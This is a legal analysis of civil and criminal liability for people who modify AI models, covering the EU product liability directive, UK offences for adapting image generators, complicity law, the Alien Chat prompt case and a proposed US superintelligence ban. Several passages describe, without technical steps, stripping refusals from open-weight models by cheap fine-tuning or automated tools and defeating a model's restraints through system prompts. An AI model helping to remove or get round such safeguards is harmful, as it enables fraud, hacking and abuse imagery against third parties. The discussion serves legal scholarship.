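Proof is easier for claimants than in an ordinary negligence case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the modifier to disclose relevant evidence, such as her training data and test results. If she doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The modifier can try to rebut either presumption. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person.

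A criminal's involvement may also matter less under the directive than in negligence. A court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability because someone else's act contributed to the damage. The example in the recitals is a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. Whether this rule helps the passer-by is less clear, because the bomber used the model to attack someone else rather than attacking the model itself. The passer-by would first have to persuade a court that the model was defective because it answered the bomber's question.

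The claimant would also have to deal with an exclusion for information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader was hurt after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The case concerned the previous directive, but the recitals to the new one repeat that information is not a product. A modifier could argue that harmful text from a model is information too. The claimant could reply that a model's refusals are a safety mechanism built into how the software works, and that a newspaper has no such mechanism to fail.

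The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone is not enough. Most victims of fraud would therefore have no claim under the directive, and neither would the falsely accused law professor unless the accusation made him ill.

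### Which states have adopted the directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* lists draft laws as of June in countries including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

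A directive does not by itself create obligations for private individuals. If a country is late in transposing the directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a modifier. The national laws may also differ slightly. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the rule easier for claimants to use.

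Each EU country still applies its own negligence law. The Commission proposed separate EU rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### Product liability in the UK and the United States

Northern Ireland must also implement the EU directive under its post-Brexit trading arrangements, but had made no significant progress by September 2026. The rest of the UK still uses a 1987 statute that Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation titled *Product liability*. The consultation provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems, including downloaded ones, as products and to clarify who is liable after a substantial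 modification. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying model. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

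The hobbyist would have a strong defence to strict liability in most states. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of tort law that many courts follow, limits strict liability to people in the business of selling such products. As in the EU, a modifier who gives away one model is in a much better position than one who charges for it.

The *Restatement* also requires that the product reach the user without substantial change. This requirement is the basis of the substantial-modification defence, which protects the original maker but not the person who made the change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory owner had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand by reaching through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a modification that destroyed a key safety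 feature, even if the modification was foreseeable.

In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court limited that decision. A teenager had lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a foreseeable modification. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, go further and may hold a manufacturer liable for the design itself if the manufacturer should have foreseen the change. An original developer's liability for a model whose safeguards have been removed could therefore vary from state to state.

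Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves other defences available, so a modifier can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else, such as a person who used the modified model to build a bomb.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A deployer (broadly, someone who uses or operates a system) who substantially modifies a system could be liable as if they were its developer, including for defective design and failure to warn. The bill would give injured people a clearer basis for suing modifiers than most state laws do, but it would not make it easier to collect money from them.

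### Dividing responsibility

More than one person can be liable for the same injury. The table gives the likely result in some simplified cases, assuming that the claimant can prove factual cause and that the directive is in force where they sue.

| What happened | Original developer | Modifier | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the hobbyist's free fiction model to injure someone | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
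| The same, but she advertised the model for crime | Probably not liable | May be liable in negligence | Liable |
| A modifier sells a chatbot that encourages a customer to harm himself | Depends on its control over the change | Liable in the EU if the chatbot is defective; open to argument elsewhere | The customer is the victim, but his own fault may reduce the award |
| A company builds the hobbyist's free model into a product that injures a customer | Depends on where the defect arose | Not liable under the EU directive | The company is liable in the EU as manufacturer |
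| A modifier sells a version with a defect that was already in the original | May be liable in the EU | Has a defence if the change did not affect the defective part | Depends on how they used it |

Suppose a court awards $1 million and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the user, 20% to the modifier and 10% to the original developer. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any of them. If the developer pays, it can try to recover $900,000 from the other two, who may have nothing. The EU directive requires joint and several liability among those liable under it. Many American states instead limit some or all defendants to their own share. A developer limited this way would pay $100,000, and the injured person would bear whatever the others could not pay.

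Joint liability makes the original developer an attractive defendant even when its share of the blame is small. Hacker and Holweg would limit this by generally not holding the original provider liable for risks that arise solely from someone else's customisation, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. This is close to New York's position after *Liriano*.

### Should developers answer for the removal of safeguards?

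The case for holding original developers responsible is that they can expect people to remove their models' safeguards. Researchers have shown repeatedly that people can do this for a few dollars, so a developer who publishes weights should foresee it. Williams and colleagues add that original developers are generally well resourced and can take effective measures to reduce risk, which is rarely true of individual modifiers. Liability would give developers a financial reason to weigh the harm from versions without safeguards before releasing a model.

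Opponents reply that no developer could accept this liability and still publish its weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against California's SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models. A company that gives its weights away cannot watch for misuse or charge customers enough to cover some of the risk, as a company selling access to a closed model can, and it would face claims for as long as copies exist. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a duty to reduce the risks of modification could make developers too restrictive.

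*The Open-Weight Paradox* emphasises that this would hurt people in countries without local AI computing. It cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer the chips that AI needs. People elsewhere often depend on models they can download and run themselves. If the main developers stopped releasing weights, some of these people would turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers in countries with weaker rules, where a court order would be harder to enforce.

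The reply is persuasive against strict liability for every harmful fine-tune. Nobody knows how to make refusals that hostile training cannot remove, so a developer could avoid that liability only by keeping the weights private. The reply is less persuasive against liability for negligence, because negligence law requires only reasonable precautions. A court could ask whether the developer tested what a hostile modifier could achieve, warned people about losing refusals by accident, and filtered the most dangerous documents out of the training data, which took few extra resources in the experiment described earlier. For an exceptionally dangerous model, the only reasonable precaution might be not to release it, but the claimant would have to prove that.

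### Defendants who cannot pay

Damages are supposed to encourage care as well as compensate victims, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. This incentive works poorly when the possible harm is much larger than a person's assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article.

Suppose a modifier who sells her models has $40,000 in savings and property, and one of those models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. For $500 she could test the model and restore its refusals, reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000. These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

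Testing that costs $500 and cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces expected harm by (0.001 − 0.0001) × $10 million = $9,000, far more than it costs. But a court can never collect more than $40,000 from the person who modified the model. Under strict liability, testing would save her an expected 0.0009 × $40,000 = $36, so she has no financial reason to spend the $500. She would need about $556,000 in assets before testing paid off. A negligence rule hardly changes this. If testing removed her liability altogether, she would save 0.001 × $40,000 = $40, or $8 if victims could identify her and win only one time in five.

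Raising the award to $100 million would make no difference, because she would still lose only $40,000. In some countries creditors can also take part of her future wages, but this rarely brings her total loss close to the size of the harm. A modifier could reduce her exposure further by publishing through a limited company with no assets, although courts may still hold her personally liable for her own negligence. Criminal penalties do not depend on wealth in the same way, but they raise separate problems of detection and proof.

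The threat of a lawsuit may still frighten people who create little risk. Defending even a weak claim can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a hobbyist might have to pay that even if she would probably win. Civil liability can therefore discourage harmless sharing while doing little to prevent the rare modification that could cause a disaster.

### Insurance

Insurance could in principle restore the incentive to take precautions. If the modifier in the example had to insure against the full $10 million, the expected cost of covering her would be $10,000 if she did not test the model and $1,000 if she did. An insurer that could see whether she had tested it would set her premium accordingly, so spending $500 on testing would lower her premium by $9,000. The insurer would also pay the victim.

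To set premiums for people who modify models, an insurer would need to estimate how likely claims are, but few have been recorded. Many modifiers could cause harm through the same weakness in one popular model, so their claims might arrive together. Some insurers are trying to reduce their exposure. Since January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts American insurance policies, has let insurers exclude generative AI from business liability cover.

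A household insurance policy might help a hobbyist, since these policies often cover accidental injury to other people. They usually exclude business activities and deliberate harm, so they are least likely to cover someone who sells models stripped of their safeguards or advertises them to criminals.

Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. This would be harder to enforce than car insurance, because police can identify a car by its number plate and stop it, but a modifier can publish a file anonymously from another country. Careful hobbyists would buy the insurance or give up, and the people most likely to cause harm would ignore the requirement. Even a $1,000 premium would be at least 20 times what the hobbyist spent on her fine-tune. Compulsory insurance would be more practical for companies that sell modified models to the public, because they have customers,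 bank accounts and an address.

The EU directive does not require anyone to buy insurance. The Commission's first report on whether product liability insurance is available is due by 9 December 2030. The directive also lets member states compensate victims through national schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable person is insolvent. A levy on original developers or hosting sites could fund such a scheme. Victims would then receive money even if the modifier had none, but the levy would make modifiers more careful only if they also paid it, according to the risks they took.

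## Crimes of adapting a model for a prohibited use

A modifier with no money has little to lose from a civil claim but can still be sent to prison. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two offences that apply directly to people who adapt a tool, including an AI model, for a prohibited use. Section 72 covers tools that generate child sexual abuse images, and section 99 covers tools that generate fake intimate images of adults. Both offences apply regardless of the developer's licence or how much computing power the modifier used.

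Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026. Section 72 had no start date on 26 August 2026, when the official text still marked it as not in force. The law firm Kingsley Napley's summary, *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), gives 29 June as the date for the whole Act, but by default a section starts only on a day that a minister appoints. Section 72 cannot be used to punish people for adapting a model before the section starts. However, anyone who still has the file on that day will be committing an offence, because the section also bans possession.

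### Generators of child sexual abuse images

Making, possessing and sharing sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones, was already a crime in the UK. But the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that models fine-tuned to make such images were not yet illegal. Someone who trained a model on abuse images could be prosecuted for possessing those images. A person who only downloaded the finished model, or who trained one on innocent photographs of a child, might have committed no offence until the model produced a sexual image. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

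Under section 72, a person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A person also commits an offence by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it covers a full set of weights, a LoRA add-on and a website that runs a modified model for customers. It probably also covers a saved set of instructions, in which case the offence does not require any change to the weights. The images can be realistic or, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not Scotland, certain pornographic drawings and cartoons of children. The offence does not cover text anywhere in the UK, so the hobbyist's fiction model falls outside it whatever stories it writes.

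The section does not expressly require the person who adapts a model to intend or know anything. The words "for use for" probably supply the mental element, because they suggest that the person must have the prohibited use in mind. English courts also presume that a serious offence requires proof of a guilty mind unless the statute clearly excludes it, as the House of Lords held in *B v DPP* (2000).

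For possession and supply, by contrast, the prosecution must prove that the model was made or adapted for the prohibited use, but not that the defendant shared that purpose. The defendant has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect. This defence fails if they ignored obvious signs, even if they honestly did not know. A separate defence protects people who were sent the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

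Neither of these defences is available to someone who makes or adapts a generator. The omission does little harm if the offence requires a purpose, because anyone who adapts a model in order to make abuse images knows they are doing so. But if a court judged the model by what it could produce, a person who gave it this ability by accident could be convicted without a defence that is open to everyone who downloads it. That odd result is a good argument for requiring a purpose.

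The factsheet supports the same reading, with an assurance that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make abuse images. However, section 72 contains no exemption for developers, so they are protected only if the courts interpret "for use" narrowly.

Defendants who rely on a defence have to "prove" it, which normally means showing that it is more likely true than not. The courts could interpret this less strictly, as the House of Lords did in 2004 with similar words in a terrorism statute. It held that a defendant only had to raise evidence of the defence, which the prosecution then had to disprove.

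The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to 12 months or more also goes on the sex offenders register. UK nationals can be prosecuted for acts abroad. The Act will also extend an existing ban on manuals about abusing children to cover guides to creating such images, but this change was also not in force in August. A person could then face up to three years in prison for possessing instructions on how to fine-tune a model for this purpose, even if they don't have a model.

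### Generators of fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". These are images that look like photographs or films of an adult who is naked or engaged in a sexual act, but are at least partly fake. The maximum sentence is three years.

The section does not cover possession or use. Creating such an image of an adult without consent has been a separate offence since 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the relevant provision into force. Only magistrates' courts can try that offence, and their sentencing powers are limited (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). English law therefore punishes a person more severely for making the tool than for making a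 picture with it, which makes some sense because one tool can produce pictures of thousands of people.

Whether someone makes or supplies a thing for this use depends on what a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think, so a modifier's private intentions are not decisive. The test requires much less than purpose and is close to negligence, because it can cover a person who never thought about misuse but should have.

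The circumstances might include the model's name, the sample pictures on its download page, the photographs used in training and the forum where the modifier announced it. A tool that removes the clothes from photographs of people would clearly fall within the section. A model that draws invented adults is probably outside it, because an invented person cannot give or refuse consent. Such a model is closer to being covered if users can easily make it draw a real person.

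Consent is not part of the definition of a generator, so a tool made for couples who want fake nude pictures of themselves counts as one. Its maker has to rely on a defence, which requires her to prove that she took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images of someone without consent.

A website operator can do this by asking users to prove who they are, rejecting photographs of other people, keeping records and closing accounts. A modifier who publishes weights loses all of these controls once somebody downloads the file. She can leave real people's names out of the training data, omit image-editing features and forbid misuse in the licence, but another modifier can cheaply undo the technical measures. A prosecutor might argue that the only effective step was not to publish. The section does not specify whether a person must go that far. If it does require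 this, there may be no lawful way to share the weights of a model of this kind.

In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will still have to decide what "all reasonable steps" means.

### Applying the two offences

Suppose a man fine-tunes an image model on photographs of a neighbour's daughter so that it will produce abuse images of her. He would be guilty under section 72, once it is in force, even if every photograph was innocent and he never generated an image. The prosecution could prove his purpose from his messages, the captions he wrote or the prompts he saved. If the daughter were 25, he would be guilty under section 99 instead. Making or adapting the model is enough under either section, even if he never shares it.

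The position is less certain for a photographer who fine-tunes a general image model on 5,000 lawful nude pictures of consenting adults. Her model may also be able to make abuse images, because the original could already depict children and her training added nudity. Under section 72, this ability alone should not make it a prohibited generator. She adapted the model for adult pictures, so she has not made a prohibited generator, and the people who download it do not possess one.

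Under section 72, learning later that some users make abuse images with her model would not by itself change the purpose for which she adapted it. She could, however, be prosecuted for assisting those users if she then kept supplying it to them. Section 99 is stricter because the use for which a person supplies the thing also matters. If she began to advertise the same file with fake pictures of actresses, a reasonable person could conclude that she was now supplying it for generating intimate images, whatever she had in mind when she trained it.

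Testers outside government may deliberately do what the offences forbid. For example, a university researcher might fine-tune a new open-weight model to find out whether its safeguards against abuse images will hold. Her good motive is not a general defence. Both sections protect people, not only police, who prove that they acted for the purposes of preventing, detecting or investigating crime. This defence fits a charity that examines a suspicious model for detectives well, but it applies less clearly to a researcher who wants to publish a comparison of safety scores.

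The researcher's test may also produce actual abuse images. Making those is a separate, more serious offence, and its crime-prevention defence applies only if making them was necessary for that purpose. Research on fake images of adults is easier to do lawfully. She can download a suspected generator without committing an offence, test it on volunteers who have consented, and keep any version she adapts on a computer nobody else can access.

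| Case | Section 72 (child abuse images) | Section 99 (fake intimate images of adults) |
|---|---|---|
| A model fine-tuned to make the prohibited images | Guilty of making or adapting; people who download it may be guilty of possession | Guilty of making or adapting; people who only download it are not |
| A general model fine-tuned on lawful adult pictures | Probably not guilty, even if the model can make abuse images | Depends on how a reasonable person would see it and what steps the modifier took |
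| A tester outside government who adapts a model to examine it | Guilty unless she proves a crime-prevention purpose or has authorisation | Has the same crime-prevention defence, and may also prove that she took all reasonable steps |

### Permission to test

The Home Office accepted that the criminal law was hindering safety work. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies could not test whether their models could make child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not check when their safeguards failed.

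Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create defences for people whom the government authorises to test whether a tool was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or can produce it. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and withdraw an authorisation. Breaking a condition can become an offence, punishable only by a fine.

The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it does not protect a tester until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but do not vote on individual authorisations, which the Home Office describes as an essentially contractual or regulatory matter.

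Section 111 does not exclude individuals, but the government has so far spoken of organisations. Its press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. An unpaid researcher working from home may find it hard to meet conditions designed to stop illegal images from leaking. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed has a similar difficulty, because somebody must decide which researchers are acting in good faith. Under section 111, a minister decides, rather than the company whose model is being tested.

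The list of offences to which the new defence can apply includes section 72 and the offence of creating a fake intimate image, but not section 99. A company could therefore get permission to generate fake intimate images as part of a test, yet still need one of section 99's own defences for adapting the model that makes them. Ministers can close this gap by amending the list through regulations, without another Act of Parliament.

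### Bans in the European Union and the United States

The EU's ban on AI systems that make these images is regulatory. It is part of the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and applies from 2 December 2026. Authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the Act does not provide for imprisonment. According to the European Parliament's announcement of the political agreement in May 2026, the ban covers supplying a system for the purpose of making such images, supplying one without reasonable measures to prevent them, and using one to make them. The rule on missing safeguards resembles the defence in section 99, and could apply to someone who modified a model without wanting to make anything illegal.

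An individual modifier might still fall outside the ban. The AI Act treats weights alone as a model, which becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A person who uploads only the weights can therefore argue that she has not supplied a system. She can also argue, as under the Act's other rules, that her supply is not commercial. The Act's exception for personal use covers someone who makes images at home for himself, but national criminal law still applies to him.

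A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise faking intimate images of a person and then making them public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply. The directive does not cover the tools used to make the images. In June 2025 the European Parliament backed wording for a proposed directive on child sexual abuse that would cover AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse crimes. The word "primarily" would protect the maker of a general model better than section 72 does, but it would also let a defendant argue that his model was mainly for something else.

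In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including fake ones. Some states also criminalise the software. Since July 2025, Tennessee has made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or other technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Possession carries one to six years in prison, distribution three to 15 and production eight to 30, depending largely on the defendant's record. These sentences are far heavier than the British ones, but the prosecution must prove that the defendant acted knowingly, whereas section 72 requires a person found with a generator to prove ignorance. The Tennessee offence does not mention adapting, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a person who fine-tunes a general model "produces" new technology. That argument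 is plausible if the resulting file was made only to generate such material.

Since January 2026, a civil rule in Texas's AI statute has prohibited people from developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation. Someone who modified a model and also intended some lawful use could avoid liability, which makes this one of the narrowest tests discussed here.

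American laws of this kind may also face a constitutional challenge that British ones do not. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that was neither obscene nor made with real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing at home obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on an older decision that protects the private possession of obscene material. The government appealed, and the charges of producing and distributing the images remained. If the Constitution protects private possession of some generated images, a ban on possessing the software that makes them is open to the same objection, though the objection is much weaker if a model reproduces the face of a real child.

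Other countries have focused on punishing people for the images. Bailie reports that South Korea, for example, has maximum sentences of seven years for creating a sexually explicit deepfake and three years for possessing or watching one.

### Helping somebody else's crime

These laws do not apply to a text model that someone has modified to help with fraud or hacking. Prosecutors would have to use older law, starting with the rules on complicity, which make a person who helps with a crime guilty of it too.

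In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foreseeing that somebody might commit it is evidence of that intention but is not enough by itself. The accomplice does not need to know the details. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The Court of Appeal held that he had to know what type of crime they were planning, but not which bank they would rob or when. Merely suspecting that they were planning something illegal would not have been enough.

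A modifier who removes a model's refusals for a customer she knows wants to write ransomware could therefore be an accomplice to his attacks, even if she doesn't know who the victims will be. The hobbyist could not be an accomplice, because she has no particular criminal or type of crime in mind.

Complicity also requires that somebody commit the main crime. The Serious Crime Act 2007 removes this requirement in England and Wales. It covers anyone who does something capable of assisting an offence while believing that the offence will be committed and that their act will assist it. This could apply to a modifier who publicly uploads a stripped model, sees 50,000 people download it from a forum for fraudsters, and feels certain that some of them will use it to commit fraud. A court could find that he believed a crime *would* follow, not just that one might. The prosecutor would still have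 to prove what the modifier believed, and the statute has a defence for people who acted reasonably.

American federal law puts more weight on whether the helper wanted the crime to succeed. Two older Supreme Court conspiracy cases show when suppliers may be liable. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The Court held that the merchants did not join the distillers' conspiracy just by selling goods they knew would be used illegally. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug company sold a small-town doctor enormous quantities of morphine by mail and encouraged him with bulk discounts. The Court upheld the company's conviction because the quantities and sales methods showed that it had joined in his illegal trade. Someone who posts a general-purpose model without refusals looks more like the sugar merchants,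 while someone who tunes a model to a fraudster's needs and sells him monthly updates looks more like the drug company.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, examines how these principles apply to people who supply AI models in Germany. It tests German statutes against a series of scenarios and concludes that when a user generates abuse images, the people responsible for the model may be criminally liable too, including independent developers and researchers as well as company representatives. Liability can depend on the type of image, the model's intended purpose and the supplier's content moderation policy. These conclusions are based on an interpretation of the statutes, not a survey of convictions.

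German courts usually treat everyday help that a criminal then exploits as punishable if the helper knows that the other person is acting solely to commit a crime. If the helper only thinks a crime is possible, the help is usually not punishable, unless the risk was so obvious that supplying it amounted to siding with a person visibly inclined to crime. Selling a made-to-order model on a criminal forum might meet that description, but uploading a model for free to an ordinary hosting site rarely would.

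### Tools for hacking and fraud

Some older offences concern the tool itself, so the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone used it to commit a crime. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. In both statutes an "article" includes programs and electronic data, which should cover model weights.

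The mental element varies a good deal among the British offences:

| Offence | What the law requires about the defendant's mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting a child abuse image generator (not in force in August 2026) | Probably a purpose of making such images | 5 years |
| Possessing or supplying one (not in force in August 2026) | The defendant must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect | 5 years |
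| Making, adapting or supplying a fake intimate image generator | A reasonable person would see it as made or supplied for that use | 3 years |
| Making or adapting a hacking tool | Intention that someone use it for hacking | 2 years |
| Supplying a hacking tool | The same intention, or belief that hacking is a likely use | 2 years |
| Making, adapting or supplying an article for fraud | Knowledge that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intention that it be used for fraud | 10 years |

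The Fraud Act would apply straightforwardly to a modifier who fine-tunes a model on thousands of successful phishing emails and sells it to fraudsters. These offences are much harder to apply to the more common case, a model with its refusals removed. Removing refusals makes a model more useful for fraud, but also for violent fiction, security research and frank medical questions, so it is difficult to say that the modifier adapted it for any one of them.

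Security professionals had this problem long before language models, because they test their clients' systems with the same programs that intruders use. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) targets tools "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and exempts authorised testing. When German security professionals challenged their country's version of the offence, the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a program's maker must have intended it for a crime, and that it is not enough that someone could use it for one.

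American law has a comparable offence for devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, a phone app that recorded other people's calls and messages, pleaded guilty to charges that included advertising such a device, and a court fined him $500,000. His advertising helped to show what the app was for, and a modifier's sales pitch could likewise help to show what an adapted model is for.

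Purpose may be easier to prove against the person who builds an application than against the person who modified the underlying model. 10a Labs described a GitHub user whose malicious instructions clearly showed that his assistant was for hacking. The person who had removed the model's safeguards had left its possible uses open.

### The Alien Chat case

A Chinese court has sent two developers to prison over the instructions they wrote for Alien Chat, a companion app in which users talked to characters played by a large language model. The developers wrote and altered the model's system prompt, the standing instructions for how it should behave in every conversation, but did not retrain the model. Many of the conversations became sexually explicit.

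In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted the two defendants of producing obscene material for profit. One was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app had about 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3 million yuan (over $400,000). Investigators sampled the chats of 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of 12,495 conversations (29%) as obscene.

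The defendants argued that they had changed the prompts to make the characters more lifelike and that users had steered the conversations towards sex. The court treated the developers as the producers because their prompts had overcome the model's built-in restraints and allowed it to keep supplying explicit text. On this reasoning, defeating a safeguard with prompts is no different from defeating it by training. A law that defined modification as a change to the weights would not have covered the defendants, but the British definition of a "thing", which includes electronic information and services, could cover a similar app if it generated prohibited images.

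The case is a poor guide to how other countries would treat the developers of such an app. Sexually explicit chat between an adult and a machine is legal in many countries, and the Chinese offence requires an intent to profit, which the hobbyist does not have. The convictions were also not final. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the developers' appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a ruling.

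## Whether modifying a powerful model should itself be a crime, and what intent it should require

Most of the offences described so far depend on why someone made or supplied a modified model. They do not cover a person who makes a very capable model more dangerous without intending any particular crime. Two American lawmakers have proposed criminalising work on the most powerful systems, whatever its purpose, for individuals as well as companies.

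### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

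Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* gives the clearest account of how the bill treats individuals. It reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, and that "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summaries give the same maximum for any person but do not specify a required state of mind. If Tom's Guide's list of offenders is complete, an engineer who follows orders at a company could be less likely to be prosecuted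 than a hobbyist who does the same work at home.

In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligence if it "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. They wrote the summary before the bill was public, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on 3 September that they had not yet released the full text. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains and omits the words about modification. Courts would apply the text of the statute rather than either summary.

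Other lawmakers may still want to use a similar phrase, which would make a model illegal because of what somebody could turn it into. A developer could break the law by releasing weights that other people could upgrade, and a hobbyist could break it by downloading them. A model's legal status could also change without any change to the file. In late 2025, an automated tool made it easy for beginners to strip refusals from models, including ones that people had downloaded long before. A similar advance in improving capabilities could turn a lawful download into a prohibited one.

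US federal gun law has a comparable rule, under which a weapon counts as a firearm if someone can readily convert it to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that applies this rule to some kits of parts, one of which a beginner had assembled in 21 minutes with common tools. The regulation lists factors for deciding what "readily" means, including time, skill, equipment and cost, and Congress could define "easily" for AI models in the same way. However, nobody knows which changes would turn a particular model into superintelligence, whereas people know what a finished gun is and how to build one.

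Most of the bill would probably not apply to the hobbyist's fiction model. It does not outperform people in most domains, and the original developer trained it with about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the amount that triggers the pause. The ban on precursor characteristics poses a greater risk to her if it applies to models of any size. Almost any chatbot can deceive humans in some sense, since a user can ask it to play a liar. Her model may also provide information about weapons that the original would have refused to give. She could reply that the original already had that knowledge and that she added none.

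According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar emphasised that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A prosecutor would therefore have little reason to start with a person who uploads a file, but someone deciding whether to upload one cannot rely on prosecutors' priorities staying the same.

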